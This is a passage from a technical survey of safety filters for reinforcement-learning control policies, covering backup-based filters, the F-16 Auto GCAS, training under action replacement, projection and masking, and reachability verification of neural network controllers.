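If the problem has a solution now, it will have one at the next step, because the filter can reuse the plan from u₁ onwards and append an action that keeps the system in B. The filter can also fall back on this older plan if the solver runs out of time. Without the terminal condition s_N ∈ B, the filter would have the same flaw as any filter that only looks a fixed time ahead.

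A predictive filter accepts at least as many states as a fixed backup policy with the same base set and horizon, because the backup policy's actions are one possible plan. But with nonlinear dynamics the optimisation is usually non-convex, and a solver can miss a plan that exists. Bastani presents shielding as an alternative that stays efficient with nonlinear dynamics, since it only requires simulation.

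### Backup control barrier functions

A backup policy can also supply the barrier function that is otherwise so hard to find. Let h be a safety margin that is negative exactly in the failure set, and let h_B be a function that is negative exactly outside B. Then

h_T(s) = min{lowest value of h(Φ(s, t)) for t from 0 to T, h_B(Φ(s, T))}

is non-negative exactly on C_T. The minimum has creases where the worst moment switches from one time to another, so the filter applies the barrier condition to each predicted moment separately. This requires the sensitivity ∂Φ/∂s, a matrix of derivatives showing how a small change in the present state alters the predicted one. If the dynamics are linear in the action, all these conditions are too, and a quadratic program finds the closest action that meets them. The program always has a solution within the action limits, because the backup policy's own action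 meets every condition.

The car shows why this works even when the safety margin is only the distance to the wall, which on its own is not a valid barrier function. After t seconds of full braking, the predicted distance is d − vt + 2.5t². If the car applies an acceleration u for a moment before it starts to brake, its predicted distance at a fixed clock time changes at the rate −t(u + 5), which contains u. The barrier condition is therefore

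−t(u + 5) + α(d − vt + 2.5t²) ≥ 0.

The constraint on u is strictest at t = v/5, when the car would stop, and there it becomes u ≤ −5 + 5α(d − v²/10)/v. The barrier function d − v²/10 gave the same limit, but here the filter needs no formula for the stopping distance.

### How often the filters intervene

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) puts shielding, backup barrier functions and gatekeeper into one notation and compares them. Shielding checks whether the backup would work if it took over after one step. Gatekeeper extends this by trying many switching times and picking the latest one that works. The comparison does not include the predictive safety filter.

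| Method | Online computation | Action when the proposal fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | one simulation of the backup | backup action |
| gatekeeper | one simulation per switching time | backup action |
| Predictive safety filter | optimisation over a sequence of actions | closest action with a safe plan |
| Backup control barrier function | one simulation with sensitivities, then a quadratic program | closest action that meets the conditions |

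Kim and colleagues point out a weakness they call "safety evaluation on backup". A filter may override a policy that would have remained safe, merely because switching to the backup at that moment would be unsafe. They prove that gatekeeper lets the policy act in every state where shielding does, because the switching times it tries include the one that shielding checks, after one step. Gatekeeper also lets the policy act wherever backup barrier functions do, except possibly at the edge of that region.

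In one simulation, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s has to get through a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through it at 3 m/s. The backup policy retreats to a pocket in the side wall. With shielding and with the backup barrier function, the robot returned to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, it hid once and then got through. Gatekeeper kept the original policy in control for 87.5% of the steps, compared with 55.3% for shielding and 28.8% for the barrier function. In a highway simulation, where the policy's own lane was clear, the figures were 100%, 67.5% and 60.8%, respectively.

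In the corridor, each decision took 1.3 ms with shielding, 10.3 ms with the barrier function and 10.9 ms with gatekeeper, or 1.3 ms when gatekeeper ran its simulations in parallel. Gatekeeper also has to predict further ahead, up to 10 seconds of the policy's own behaviour in the corridor, so its decisions depend on a longer forecast of the obstacle. Each result averages only five trials, in scenarios that suit gatekeeper, so the percentages are less general than the proofs. Panagou, one of the review's authors, also helped to develop gatekeeper.

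### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used a filter of this type, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. It takes control of an F-16 that is about to fly into the ground. It supervises a human pilot, but the check would be the same if the controller were a neural network.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled it level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

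The backup policy is always to roll to wings level and then pull up at 5 g. The system compares the predicted path of this manoeuvre with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer, and takes over when the path meets the buffer. It keeps control until the aircraft is going to clear the terrain. The designers preferred one verified manoeuvre to a path optimised for each situation, partly because pilots recognised it from their training. Other systems choose from several manoeuvres. A related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine and can wait to take over until the last one available is about to become impossible.

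Pilots would not have accepted a system that intervened too early. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From their choices, the developers derived a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the manoeuvre would still clear the ground. If the system takes over later than that, an alert pilot would already have acted.

The developers' first requirement was "do no harm", followed by "do not interfere" and then "prevent collisions". Auto GCAS does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or after a failure in a subsystem it relies on, and the pilot can switch it off. Its protection therefore depends on many more conditions than the set C_T does. The terrain buffers allow for errors in the map and the predicted path.

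### Learning the backup policy with PS2-RL

Engineers usually write backup policies by hand, and these policies often recover the system from only a small part of the maximal safe set. Yun and colleagues instead train one by reinforcement learning. Their method, PS2-RL, trains the backup policy in its first phase and the policy that does the task in its second.

In the first phase, the learner starts outside B and an episode ends when it reaches B or fails. Its score, the safe-arrival value, is βᴺ if it reaches B safely after N steps and 0 if it never does, with β between 0 and 1. For β = 0.99, arriving after 50 steps scores 0.61 and arriving after 100 steps scores 0.37. The learner thus prefers arriving to failing, and arriving early to arriving late, which matters because C_T counts only arrivals within the horizon. The value satisfies

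Q(s, a) = b(s) + βc(s)Q(s′, π(s′)),

where b is 1 in B and 0 elsewhere, c is 1 in states that are neither in B nor failures and 0 elsewhere, and π is the backup policy. Standard algorithms can learn Q because the corresponding update for the best policy is a contraction. Unlike the discounted safety value function from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, this discount cannot make an unsafe state look safe, because the exact value is positive only if the policy arrives. Errors in the learned Q do not affect the proof either, since the filter simulates the trained policy and never consults Q.

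The second phase freezes the backup policy and trains the task policy with a projection layer at its output. This layer solves the backup barrier function's quadratic program, replacing the network's action with the closest one that satisfies all the constraints (89 inequalities for a simulated vehicle and 110 for a drone). Because the layer is differentiable, the learning algorithm can compute how changes to the network affect the projected action, so it trains the network for the actions the machine will carry out. As with other safety filters, the guarantee does not depend on what the network has learned.

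### Results on two simulated tasks

Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on two tasks whose goals conflict with the safety rule. In the first, a vehicle has to follow a path that swings 2.5 m to either side of a lane's centre, but it may move only 1.8 m from the centre. In the second, a drone with ten state variables has to fly a vertical loop whose top is at 3.5 m, half a metre above the ceiling.

They compared the method with seven baselines. Two used the learning algorithm SAC with a penalty for each unsafe step, set to 1 in one baseline and 1,000 in the other. Two more, SAC-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization (CPO), limited the expected cost. The fifth, CBF-RL, filtered actions with a conventional barrier function. The last two were model predictive shielding and PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup policy. They trained every method with ten random seeds and tested each policy on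 1,000 episodes, for a total of 10,000 episodes per method and task. The errors in the table are root-mean-square distances from the path, averaged over the middle half of the seeds.

| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: lateral error (m) | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 | 47.3% | 1.00 |
| SAC, high penalty | 100% | 1.11 | 99.9% | 1.14 |
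| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 | 58.6% | 1.94 |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 | 70.0% | 10.62 |
| CBF-RL | 100% | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 | 100% | 1.99 |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 |

The learned backup policy cut the lateral error from 0.97 m to 0.53 m. No safe policy can bring it to zero, because the path leaves the lane. Even a vehicle that followed the path exactly inside the lane and the lane's edge everywhere else would have an error of 0.35 m. The gain came partly from less accurate control of speed, which the reward weighted much less. The speed error rose from 0.43 to 0.80 m/s.

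The improvement comes from a larger safe set. On the lane task, the backup policy reached B within one second from 33% of tested states, up from 23%. For the drone, Yun and colleagues sampled states close to those on the loop, and the backup succeeded from 84% of them, up from 60%. Just below the ceiling, where a larger safe set matters most for the task, the share rose from 35.5% to 69.3%.

A separate experiment measured how close C_T can get to the maximal safe set. With a backup policy trained for a three-second horizon, rather than the one-second horizon used in the table, C_T covered 98.18% of the safe set that a Hamilton–Jacobi grid solver found for the vehicle. This figure is for one slice of a three-dimensional system, at a speed of 5 m/s. The same comparison cannot be computed on a grid for the ten-dimensional drone.

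Model predictive shielding failed on the lane task, even though its proof rules out such failures in an exact model. Yun and colleagues suspect that rapid switching between controllers at the edge of the safe set caused them. The starting states may also have contributed. The experiment accepted a starting state if PS2-RL's backup policy could recover from it, but shielding used a different recovery policy, and its proof covers only states from which its own policy can recover.

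The high-penalty baseline never left the lane in 10,000 episodes, but it has no safety proof. Each of its ten policies passed 1,000 episodes, so with 95% confidence each policy's failure rate is below about 0.3% for starting states drawn in the same way. The proof for PS2-RL covers every starting state in C_T, including rare ones that a test would miss, and it still holds if someone retrains the network or changes the reward. The penalty does not guarantee safety, and with the same weight of 1,000, some of the drone policies broke through the ceiling, though by at most 4 mm. On the lane task, the penalised policy also had twice the lateral error of PS2-RL.

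PS2-RL depends on its projection layer for safety. When the trained network was tested without the layer, no episode of the drone was safe, and the drone overshot the ceiling by 49 cm on average, because the network had learned to rely on the layer instead of avoiding the ceiling itself. Adding a layer only after training kept the drone safe but made it less accurate.

The computation is fast enough for control. On one graphics processor, a decision took 0.34 ms for the vehicle and 0.62 ms for the drone, which acts every 20 ms. Adding two side walls to the drone task raised the number of inequalities to 312 and the time to 0.82 ms, and all episodes remained safe. Doubling the number of state variables would require about eight times as much computation for the sensitivities, a modest increase compared with that of a grid-based method, but the largest system tested had only ten state variables.

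All of these results come from simulations without wind, sensor noise or delay, in which the filter's model and the simulated machine follow the same deterministic equations, as the proof requires. The proof covers only the moments when the policy acts, and extending it to the time between them requires further conditions on the dynamics and the control rate. If a differentiable simulator replaced the written equations, the layer's conditions would generally be linear approximations and would need an extra safety margin. Yun and colleagues have not tested that version or run PS2-RL on hardware.

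## Training a policy under a safety filter

A safety filter works with any policy, so it can protect a machine from the start of training, when the network's actions are random. But the filter sometimes replaces the action the network proposes, which changes what the network learns. The effect depends on how the filter chooses the replacement and what the learning algorithm records about it.

### Replacement, projection and masking

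Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods by how they keep the agent's actions within A_C(s), the set of safe actions in state s. If the braking car, again 10.49 m from the wall at 10.2 m/s, can accelerate at anything from −5 to +5 m/s², its safe actions run from −5 to −4.57 m/s². The policy proposes p = +2 m/s².

Action replacement carries out

a = p if p is in A_C(s), and a = ψ(s) otherwise,

where ψ(s) is a safe action that need not have anything to do with p. It can come from a failsafe controller, which for the car brakes at 5 m/s², or the filter can draw it at random from A_C(s). Random drawing spreads exploration evenly over the safe actions, but a policy that often proposes unsafe actions then behaves largely at random. With a failsafe controller, the learner sees the same emergency action again and again. Kochdumper and colleagues warn that the replacement can be so different from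 the proposal that the agent never completes its task. For example, a drone that tries to pass a post slightly too closely, and whose failsafe action is to hover, may stop in front of the post every time.

Action projection carries out the closest safe action,

a = the action in A_C(s) that minimises ‖a − p‖,

which for the car is −4.57 m/s². The quadratic programs of control barrier functions and the predictive safety filter both work this way. Every rejected proposal ends up on the boundary of A_C(s), so the learner tries boundary actions far more often than the safe actions inside. If the car's policy chose uniformly between −5 and +5, projection would turn about 96% of its choices into exactly −4.57.

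Projection also uses up the safety margin. Braking at 4.57 m/s² puts the car on the boundary of the maximal safe set, where full braking is the only safe action left. Krasowski and colleagues saw the same effect in experiments when a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly left only a very small set of safe actions. Small numerical errors could then leave the optimisation without a solution, so projection needs a fallback, such as the previous plan or a failsafe controller.

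Action masking removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If there are finitely many actions, the masked policy is

π_C(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s), summing over all b in A_C(s),

for safe actions, and zero for the others. If the policy gives two safe actions probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 and the rest are unsafe, masking raises these to 0.25 and 0.75. The policy's relative preferences survive, so masking disturbs exploration least. An algorithm that learns the value of each action must also apply the mask when it looks up the best action in the next state. Otherwise it counts on rewards from actions it will never be able to take.

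For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the full range of actions [l, u] to the safe range [l_C, u_C]:

a = l_C + (p − l)(u_C − l_C)/(u − l).

This changes the car's action from +2 to −4.70. Masking needs the whole set of safe actions, whereas replacement needs only one safe action. Kochdumper and colleagues note that the safe set often has a complicated, non-convex shape, but the formula works only for boxes. Krasowski and colleagues also require the safe box to have the same centre as the box of all actions. The car has no such safe box in this state, because no interval centred on zero fits between −5 and −4.57.

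### Shields over finite-state models

If a system has finitely many states, a program can find the maximal safe set exactly. It starts with all states outside the failure set, removes every state in which each action could lead to a failure or to a removed state, and repeats until there are no more states to remove.

Suppose the car acts once a second, its speed v is a multiple of 5 m/s, and its distance d from the wall is a multiple of 2.5 m. One second of full braking from 10 m/s moves it 7.5 m. The first round removes all states at 10 m/s with less than 7.5 m left. The state with exactly 7.5 m left survives this round because the car reaches the wall without passing it. But the car is still moving at 5 m/s when it gets there, and the first round removes that state too, so the second round removes the state at 7.5 m. After three rounds, the remaining states are exactly those with d ≥ v²/10.

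A filter built on such a model is called a shield. Krasowski and colleagues describe one of the earliest, which Alshiekh and colleagues published in 2018. The engineer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, which can express conditions on the order of events, such as "do not enter the crossing until the light is green". A program turns the rule into an automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks what has happened so far, and checks which actions could break the rule. The agent ranks several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. If none of the ranked actions is safe, the shield picks a safe action at random.

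Shields can enforce more complex rules than staying out of a failure set. But the computation needed to build the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states, so Krasowski and colleagues consider the method suitable only for small state spaces. For a continuous machine, the engineer also has to show that the finite model covers everything the machine can do.

### What to record after an intervention

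A reinforcement learning algorithm learns from records of the form (state, action, reward, next state). After an intervention, the next state and the reward come from the action that the machine carried out, but the record could contain either that action or the proposal. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options. For the car under projection, they are:

| Option | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
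|---|---|---|
| Naive | +2 | reward for braking at 4.57 |
| Adaption penalty | +2 | the same reward minus a penalty |
| Safe action | −4.57 | reward for braking at 4.57 |
| Both | one record with +2, one with −4.57 | with the penalty for +2, without it for −4.57 |

Whether to record the policy's proposed action or the filter's safe action depends on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms, such as PPO, assume that the current policy chose every recorded action. If the recorded action is one the policy almost never chooses, the update is wrong. Off-policy algorithms, such as TD3 and SAC, can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose, so they can treat the filter's actions as expert demonstrations. In the pendulum test of Krasowski and colleagues, a version of PPO that recorded the safe action under projection still needed the filter in 28% of steps after training, and its average reward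 was −0.52. With the adaption penalty, it needed no interventions and its average reward was −0.14. TD3 had no such problem when recording the safe action, and its average reward was −0.07.

The penalty can be constant or grow with the size of the correction. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) got their best results by subtracting α‖p − a‖² from the reward, where α is an adjustable weight. For the car, the squared correction is 6.57², or about 43.

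In theory, this penalty does not change which behaviour is best. The filter never corrects a policy that already proposes the best safe action, so that policy incurs no penalty. In practice, a policy adds random variation to its actions while it learns. Near the boundary of the safe set, this variation triggers corrections, so a large penalty pushes the policy away from the boundary even if the best actions are there.

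### When different proposals have the same result

At 10.49 m and 10.2 m/s, projection replaces the actions +2, 0 and −3 with the same braking at 4.57 m/s², so all three lead to the same next state and reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing and analyses how it interferes with learning.

Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate q(s, a), the return to expect after action a in state s. For a deterministic policy π with weights θ, they improve the policy by following

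∇_θ J = E[∇_θ π(s) · ∇_a q(s, a)],

where J is the expected return. A perfect critic gives all the aliased proposals the same value, so its slope ∇_a q is zero there. Even if braking at 5 m/s² were better, the slope at +2 would not show it. If there are several action variables, the slope vanishes only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and the policy can still learn to move along it.

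An engineer can treat the filter as part of the environment, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, or as the last layer of the policy, as PS2-RL does. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same either way. The learning updates are also identical for algorithms with random policies and a critic that values only states, such as A2C, but they differ for deterministic policies. If the filter is a layer of the policy, the derivative of the projection in the direction perpendicular to the boundary is zero, so that part of the learning signal is always lost. If the filter is part of the environment, losing that signal depends on the critic being accurate, and a real critic's errors can leave a nonzero gradient.

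Their experiments agree with this analysis. They trained TD3, which has a deterministic policy, on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, managing a building's energy use, and steering around obstacles. Without any remedy, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better than treating it as part of the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the two performed similarly. Several runs with the filter inside the policy did not converge.

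Penalising corrections restores the missing signal, because a proposal of +2 then scores worse than one of −3. When the filter is inside the policy, however, the zero derivative also blocks the signal from a penalty on the reward. Markgraf and colleagues therefore add another critic that predicts future corrections and pass its slope directly to the unfiltered proposal. The better of two versions, one with this critic and one with a simpler penalty on the present correction, matched or beat the penalised environment version on every task but needed 3 to 12 times the computing time. On the obstacle task, where the best path runs close to unsafe regions, every remedy slightly lowered A2C's return.

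### The pendulum and quadrotor benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane and has six state variables. All the filters used the same robust control invariant set, a zonotope computed with the method of Schäfer and colleagues. They trained five algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN, and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions) with ten random seeds each. Training lasted 60,000 steps for the pendulum and 200,000 for the quadrotor.

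None of the filtered agents violated the safety constraints, whereas the unfiltered ones did so during training, even after their rewards had levelled off. With the naive record, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest reward on the quadrotor, averaged over the five algorithms, and triggered the filter less often than projection did. Masking worked well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor.

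The adaption penalty gave the highest rewards for both replacement and projection, and filtered agents trained with it outperformed the average unfiltered agent. Recording the safe action improved projection on average but made replacement worse, probably because replacement changes the action more, so the recorded action is less typical of the policy. Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement with a penalty as a simple first choice, and projection mainly for engineers who already have a barrier function or a predictive controller.

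Both tasks reward the agent for staying near an equilibrium at the centre of the safe set, so safety and reward rarely conflict. This favours penalties and may explain why random replacement did so well, since any safe action keeps the system near its target. The methods could rank differently on a task whose best path runs along the edge of the safe set.

### The filtered decision process

Many researchers have assumed that a filter limits how well a policy can eventually perform. Oh and colleagues prove that an ideal filter does not. They compare two problems. In the safety-critical decision process, the learner has to maximise its expected discounted reward using only policies that never enter the failure set. In the filtered decision process, the learner can propose anything, but a filter φ changes each proposal p into the action φ(s, p). The transition model and the reward become

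T_φ(s′ | s, p) = T(s′ | s, φ(s, p)) and r_φ(s, p) = r(s, φ(s, p)).

The states are those in the maximal safe set, and the actions and discount factor are unchanged. For the learner, this is an ordinary Markov decision process in which every action is safe.

The theorem requires a perfect filter, one that always returns an action in A_safe(s), the actions certain to keep the system in the maximal safe set, and never changes a proposal already in A_safe(s). The best achievable return V in the filtered process satisfies

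V(s) = max over p of {r(s, φ(s, p)) + γE[V(s′)]},

where s′ is the state that follows the action φ(s, p). As p ranges over all actions, φ(s, p) ranges over exactly A_safe(s). It cannot leave this set, and it reaches every action in it because the filter doesn't change safe proposals. The equation is therefore the same as

V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of {r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]},

which defines the best return that any safe policy can achieve. Because γ is below 1, the update is a contraction and the equation has only one bounded solution, so the two problems have the same optimal value. Any policy also produces the same behaviour in the filtered process as it does on the real system with the filter attached. If training gets within ε of the best return in the filtered process, the policy and filter together are within ε of the best safe policy.

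This argument does not depend on which action the filter substitutes for an unsafe one. Replacement and projection therefore have the same optimum, and in the benchmark they differ in how quickly and reliably an algorithm reaches it.

Some of the theorem's assumptions are mild: rewards must be bounded, the dynamics and the reward must not change over time, and every episode must start in the maximal safe set. The theorem also assumes a perfect filter, which is much harder to obtain because it requires the maximal safe set, and engineers can compute that set only for small systems. With a stricter filter, the same proof shows that training can find the best policy among those the filter allows, which may be much worse than the best safe policy. For example, a car whose barrier function has α = 1 brakes earlier than it needs to, and training cannot recover the lost time.

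The theorem shows that an algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes also converges on filtered ones, provided its usual conditions, such as trying every action often enough, still hold under the filter. Tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each state and action, has been proven to converge under such conditions. Training a large neural network has no comparable guarantee, with or without a filter. The theorem also doesn't limit how long training can take.

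### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments. In Goal, a small wheeled robot drives to a target without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In Circle, the robot earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a wall. The robot observes 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second, which is far too many to compute a safety value function on a grid, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the function and a fallback policy.

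Two filters use these networks. The value-based filter rejects an action when the learned value function indicates danger. The rollout-based filter, a form of model predictive shielding, simulates up to 100 steps of the fallback policy and uses a practical standstill as the base set, so errors in the learned networks can make it too strict but not unsafe.

Oh and colleagues trained the task policy with SAC and five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The rollout-based filter allowed no violations on either task. The value-based filter allowed some because its learned value function was sometimes wrong, but it led to fewer violations than unfiltered SAC or constrained policy optimization. They tried several safety thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations, so its results benefited from tuning.

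Both filters matched or exceeded the returns of the unfiltered methods. On Circle, the policy trained with the rollout-based filter learned faster and reached a clearly higher final return than with any other method. This may be because driving faster for more reward also brings the robot closer to the wall, so an unfiltered learner wastes many episodes on crashes.

These returns are consistent with the theorem but do not test it directly. The rollout-based filter is safe but not perfect, because it rejects any action from which the learned fallback cannot stop in time, even if a better fallback could. The best safe return on these tasks is unknown, so the returns can only be compared with those of other algorithms. The count of zero violations excludes the filter's own training, which took 2 million simulated steps and presumably included many collisions. Collisions are harmless in a simulator,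 but they would matter to anyone training from scratch on a real robot.

### Does a filter lower performance?

An experiment by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues shows why people believe that filters hurt performance. They trained PPO to fly a simulated drone along a figure-eight path and tested each policy with and without a predictive safety filter. The highest possible return was 250, but no safe policy could reach it because the position limits were 5% tighter than the path.

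| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

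Adding a filter to the policy in the first row lowered its return by 22 points. Training with the filter recovered 14 of them, so most of the loss came from the mismatch between policy and filter. The theorem does not cover the remaining 8 points, because it compares the filtered policy with the best safe policy, and the policy that achieved the return of 222 broke the limits.

The advantage over a policy trained with a simple violation penalty was about 4 points, which is small next to a standard deviation of about 14. The filter helped more during training, when the learner almost never broke the limits. The few violations occurred because the filter used soft constraints then. The filtered learner also passed a return of 200 with 2.5 times fewer simulated steps, but each step took about five times as long to compute, so it needed about twice as much time in this simulator.

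Without the filter, the α = 1 policy could hardly fly, while the α = 10 policy flew as well as it did with the filter but still broke the limits. On a real Crazyflie drone with the filter attached, the policy trained with the filter achieved a return of 316.1 out of a possible 375, compared with 311.7 for a policy trained with a violation penalty and 263.5 for one trained with neither.

### A humanoid that loses coordination

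Adding a safety filter after training can cause unsafe behaviour as well as lower the return. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) studied policies that make a humanoid robot follow a reference motion, such as reaching forward. They added a barrier-function filter to keep the body away from obstacles. In one simulation, the filter kept the torso clear of an obstacle, but the robot then bent sharply forward and raised a knee, which it did not do with the filter off. One of its hands hit a second obstacle before the robot had recovered.

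Mohnot and colleagues trace such failures to several mismatches. The policy was trained without the filter's corrections, so it responds to them badly. Its reward still favours following the reference, so if the reference passes through an obstacle, the policy keeps acting against the filter's corrections and the robot shakes. The policy also has no information about where the obstacles are.

These failures do not contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues. They call their policy "filter-agnostic" because it needs no special knowledge of the filter, but it still has to train with the filter active, since a policy that is optimal without a filter can be arbitrarily bad with one. The humanoid's filter is also far from perfect as the theorem defines it. When it cannot satisfy all its constraints, it relaxes them with a penalty, and Mohnot and colleagues claim no unconditional safety guarantee.

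A more serious challenge comes from training with the filter on, the approach the theorem supports. Mohnot and colleagues further trained two existing policies, TWIST2 and SONIC, on generated household scenes. The table shows how much of the time the robot violated a constraint after this training, with the filter on in every test.

| Further training | TWIST2 | SONIC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 23.8% | 20.5% |
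| With the filter | 19.3% | 14.2% |
| With the filter and penalties | 15.5% | 13.4% |
| With the filter and constraint information | 5.0% | 12.4% |
| With the filter, penalties and constraint information (CoFiT) | 1.7% | 11.3% |

Training with the filter helped only modestly by itself. For TWIST2, the largest gain came from adding information about the nearest constraint to the policy's inputs: how close it is, how fast the robot is approaching it, and which changes in action would move the robot away. The theorem assumes the policy already has this information, because it applies to a Markov decision process in which the policy observes the whole state. A policy whose inputs are the same whether an obstacle is to the left or the right of the hand has to act the same way in both cases, however long it trains.

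CoFiT, the full method, follows the reference less closely than training with the filter alone. The average position error rose from 3.8 to 4.3 cm for TWIST2 and from 12.6 to 13.1 cm for SONIC. Some of this is unavoidable because the reference passes through obstacles.

When a real Unitree G1 humanoid reached past a basketball, operators had to stop five of ten trials with the TWIST2 policy trained without the filter because the robot thrashed violently. They stopped none of the ten with CoFiT, and the time in violation fell from 47% to 8%. With SONIC, they stopped no trials of either version, and violations fell from 7.6% to 5.2%, but the position error more than doubled. The hardware trials did not include a policy trained with the filter alone, so they do not show how much of the improvement required CoFiT's additions.

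## Verifying the trained policy without a filter

A safety filter keeps the machine safe whatever the network proposes, but it has to run for as long as the machine does. The alternative is to prove before deployment that the trained network is safe by itself. Once training has ended, the policy π is a fixed function. Substituting it into the transition model gives a system in which nobody has any choices left to make:

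s′ = f(s, π(s), d).

The trained network and the known dynamics form a closed loop, because the state determines the network's action and the action determines the next state. Verifying the policy means showing that no trajectory from the permitted starting states enters the failure set.

### One cycle of the analysis

Closed-loop reachability follows a whole set of states at once. Each cycle has four steps:

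1. Bound the network's outputs over the current set of states.
2. Push the set and these bounds through the dynamics, which gives a new set containing every possible next state.
3. Check that the new set does not overlap the failure set.
4. Start again from the new set.

Suppose the braking car is between 20 and 21 m from the wall, its speed is between 9 and 10 m/s, and the network's output is between −5 and −4 m/s² for every state in this box. After 0.1 seconds, the car is closest to the wall if it started at 20 m and 10 m/s and braked at 4 m/s², which leaves 20 − 1 + 0.02 = 19.02 m. The largest possible distance is 21 − 0.9 + 0.025, or about 20.13 m. The speed is between 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 and 10 − 0.4 = 9.6 m/s. The car is still at least 19.02 m from the wall, so it is safe for this step. The next cycle needs new output bounds, because the network's output may be different in the new box.

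Bounding the outputs is the hard part of the first step. A typical network alternates linear maps with a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verifier encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input x is between −1 and 3, for example, the output is at most 0.75(x + 1) and at least αx, for any α from 0 to 1 that the verifier chooses. If x cannot change sign, ReLU is linear and the bounds are exact. The verifier substitutes these lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and obtains two linear functions of the state that enclose the action. If they are too far apart, it splits the box and bounds each part separately. Fewer ReLU inputs change sign in a smaller box, so the bounds get tighter. A graphics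 processor can work on tens of thousands of parts at once.

If a box overlaps the failure set, the result is inconclusive, because the box also contains states that the car cannot reach. Verification tools therefore also simulate individual trajectories to look for a real failure.

### Why the boxes grow

The car's box started 1 m long and 1 m/s wide and grew by about a tenth in both directions. Some of this growth may not be real. Suppose that at these speeds the network brakes at v − 5, which is 5 m/s² at 10 m/s and 4 m/s² at 9 m/s. The next speed is then

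v′ = v + 0.1(5 − v) = 0.9v + 0.5,

which is between 8.6 and 9.5 m/s. The true range of speeds shrinks by a tenth because faster cars brake harder. The box calculation combines the highest speed with the weakest braking, which never occur together, so its range widens by a tenth. If this continues for ten steps, the true range is 0.35 m/s wide and the computed one 2.6 m/s. The policy brings the speeds together while the analysis spreads them apart.

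*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) calls this accumulation of error the wrapping effect. Rotation also causes it. The smallest upright box around a square turned by 45° has sides 1.41 times as long as the square's. After eight such turns the square is back in its original position, but if the analysis turns the previous box each time and draws a new upright box around it, the sides of the last box are 16 times too long.

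Splitting the starting set reduces the error. With ten slices of the car's speed range, the computed range after ten steps is 0.57 m/s wide instead of 2.6 m/s. But ten slices for each of four state variables make 10,000 boxes. Better set shapes can reduce the error without splitting, such as a zonotope, which can rotate with the set it encloses.

Another remedy is to track how the action depends on the state. If the analysis carries the formula 0.9v + 0.5 forward instead of a range of speeds, the false growth disappears. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls this symbolic reachability. Its tool, CLIPPER, starts with plain boxes and uses symbolic bounds, which take more computation, only at the steps where the safety check fails. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early closed-loop methods, which passed the network's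 bounds to a separate reachability program, often had large over-approximation errors. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) improves performance by combining the forward analysis with a backward one.

### From a finite horizon to all time

A proof for 50 steps does not cover later steps. To extend it to all time, the engineer has to show that the last reachable set lies inside a terminal set, which contains no failure states and which the system never leaves under this policy. If the example network always brakes at between 4 and 5 m/s² while the car is moving, every car in the starting box has stopped after 2.5 seconds, at least 7.5 m from the wall. This extends the proof only if the network never accelerates the car from a standstill, which the verifier has to check separately. A network that made the car creep forward from rest would pass the 2.5-second analysis,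 but the car would hit the wall later.

Sometimes the analysis itself produces an invariant set. If the set computed for step T fits inside the starting set, every trajectory is back in the starting set after T steps, and the same proof applies again.

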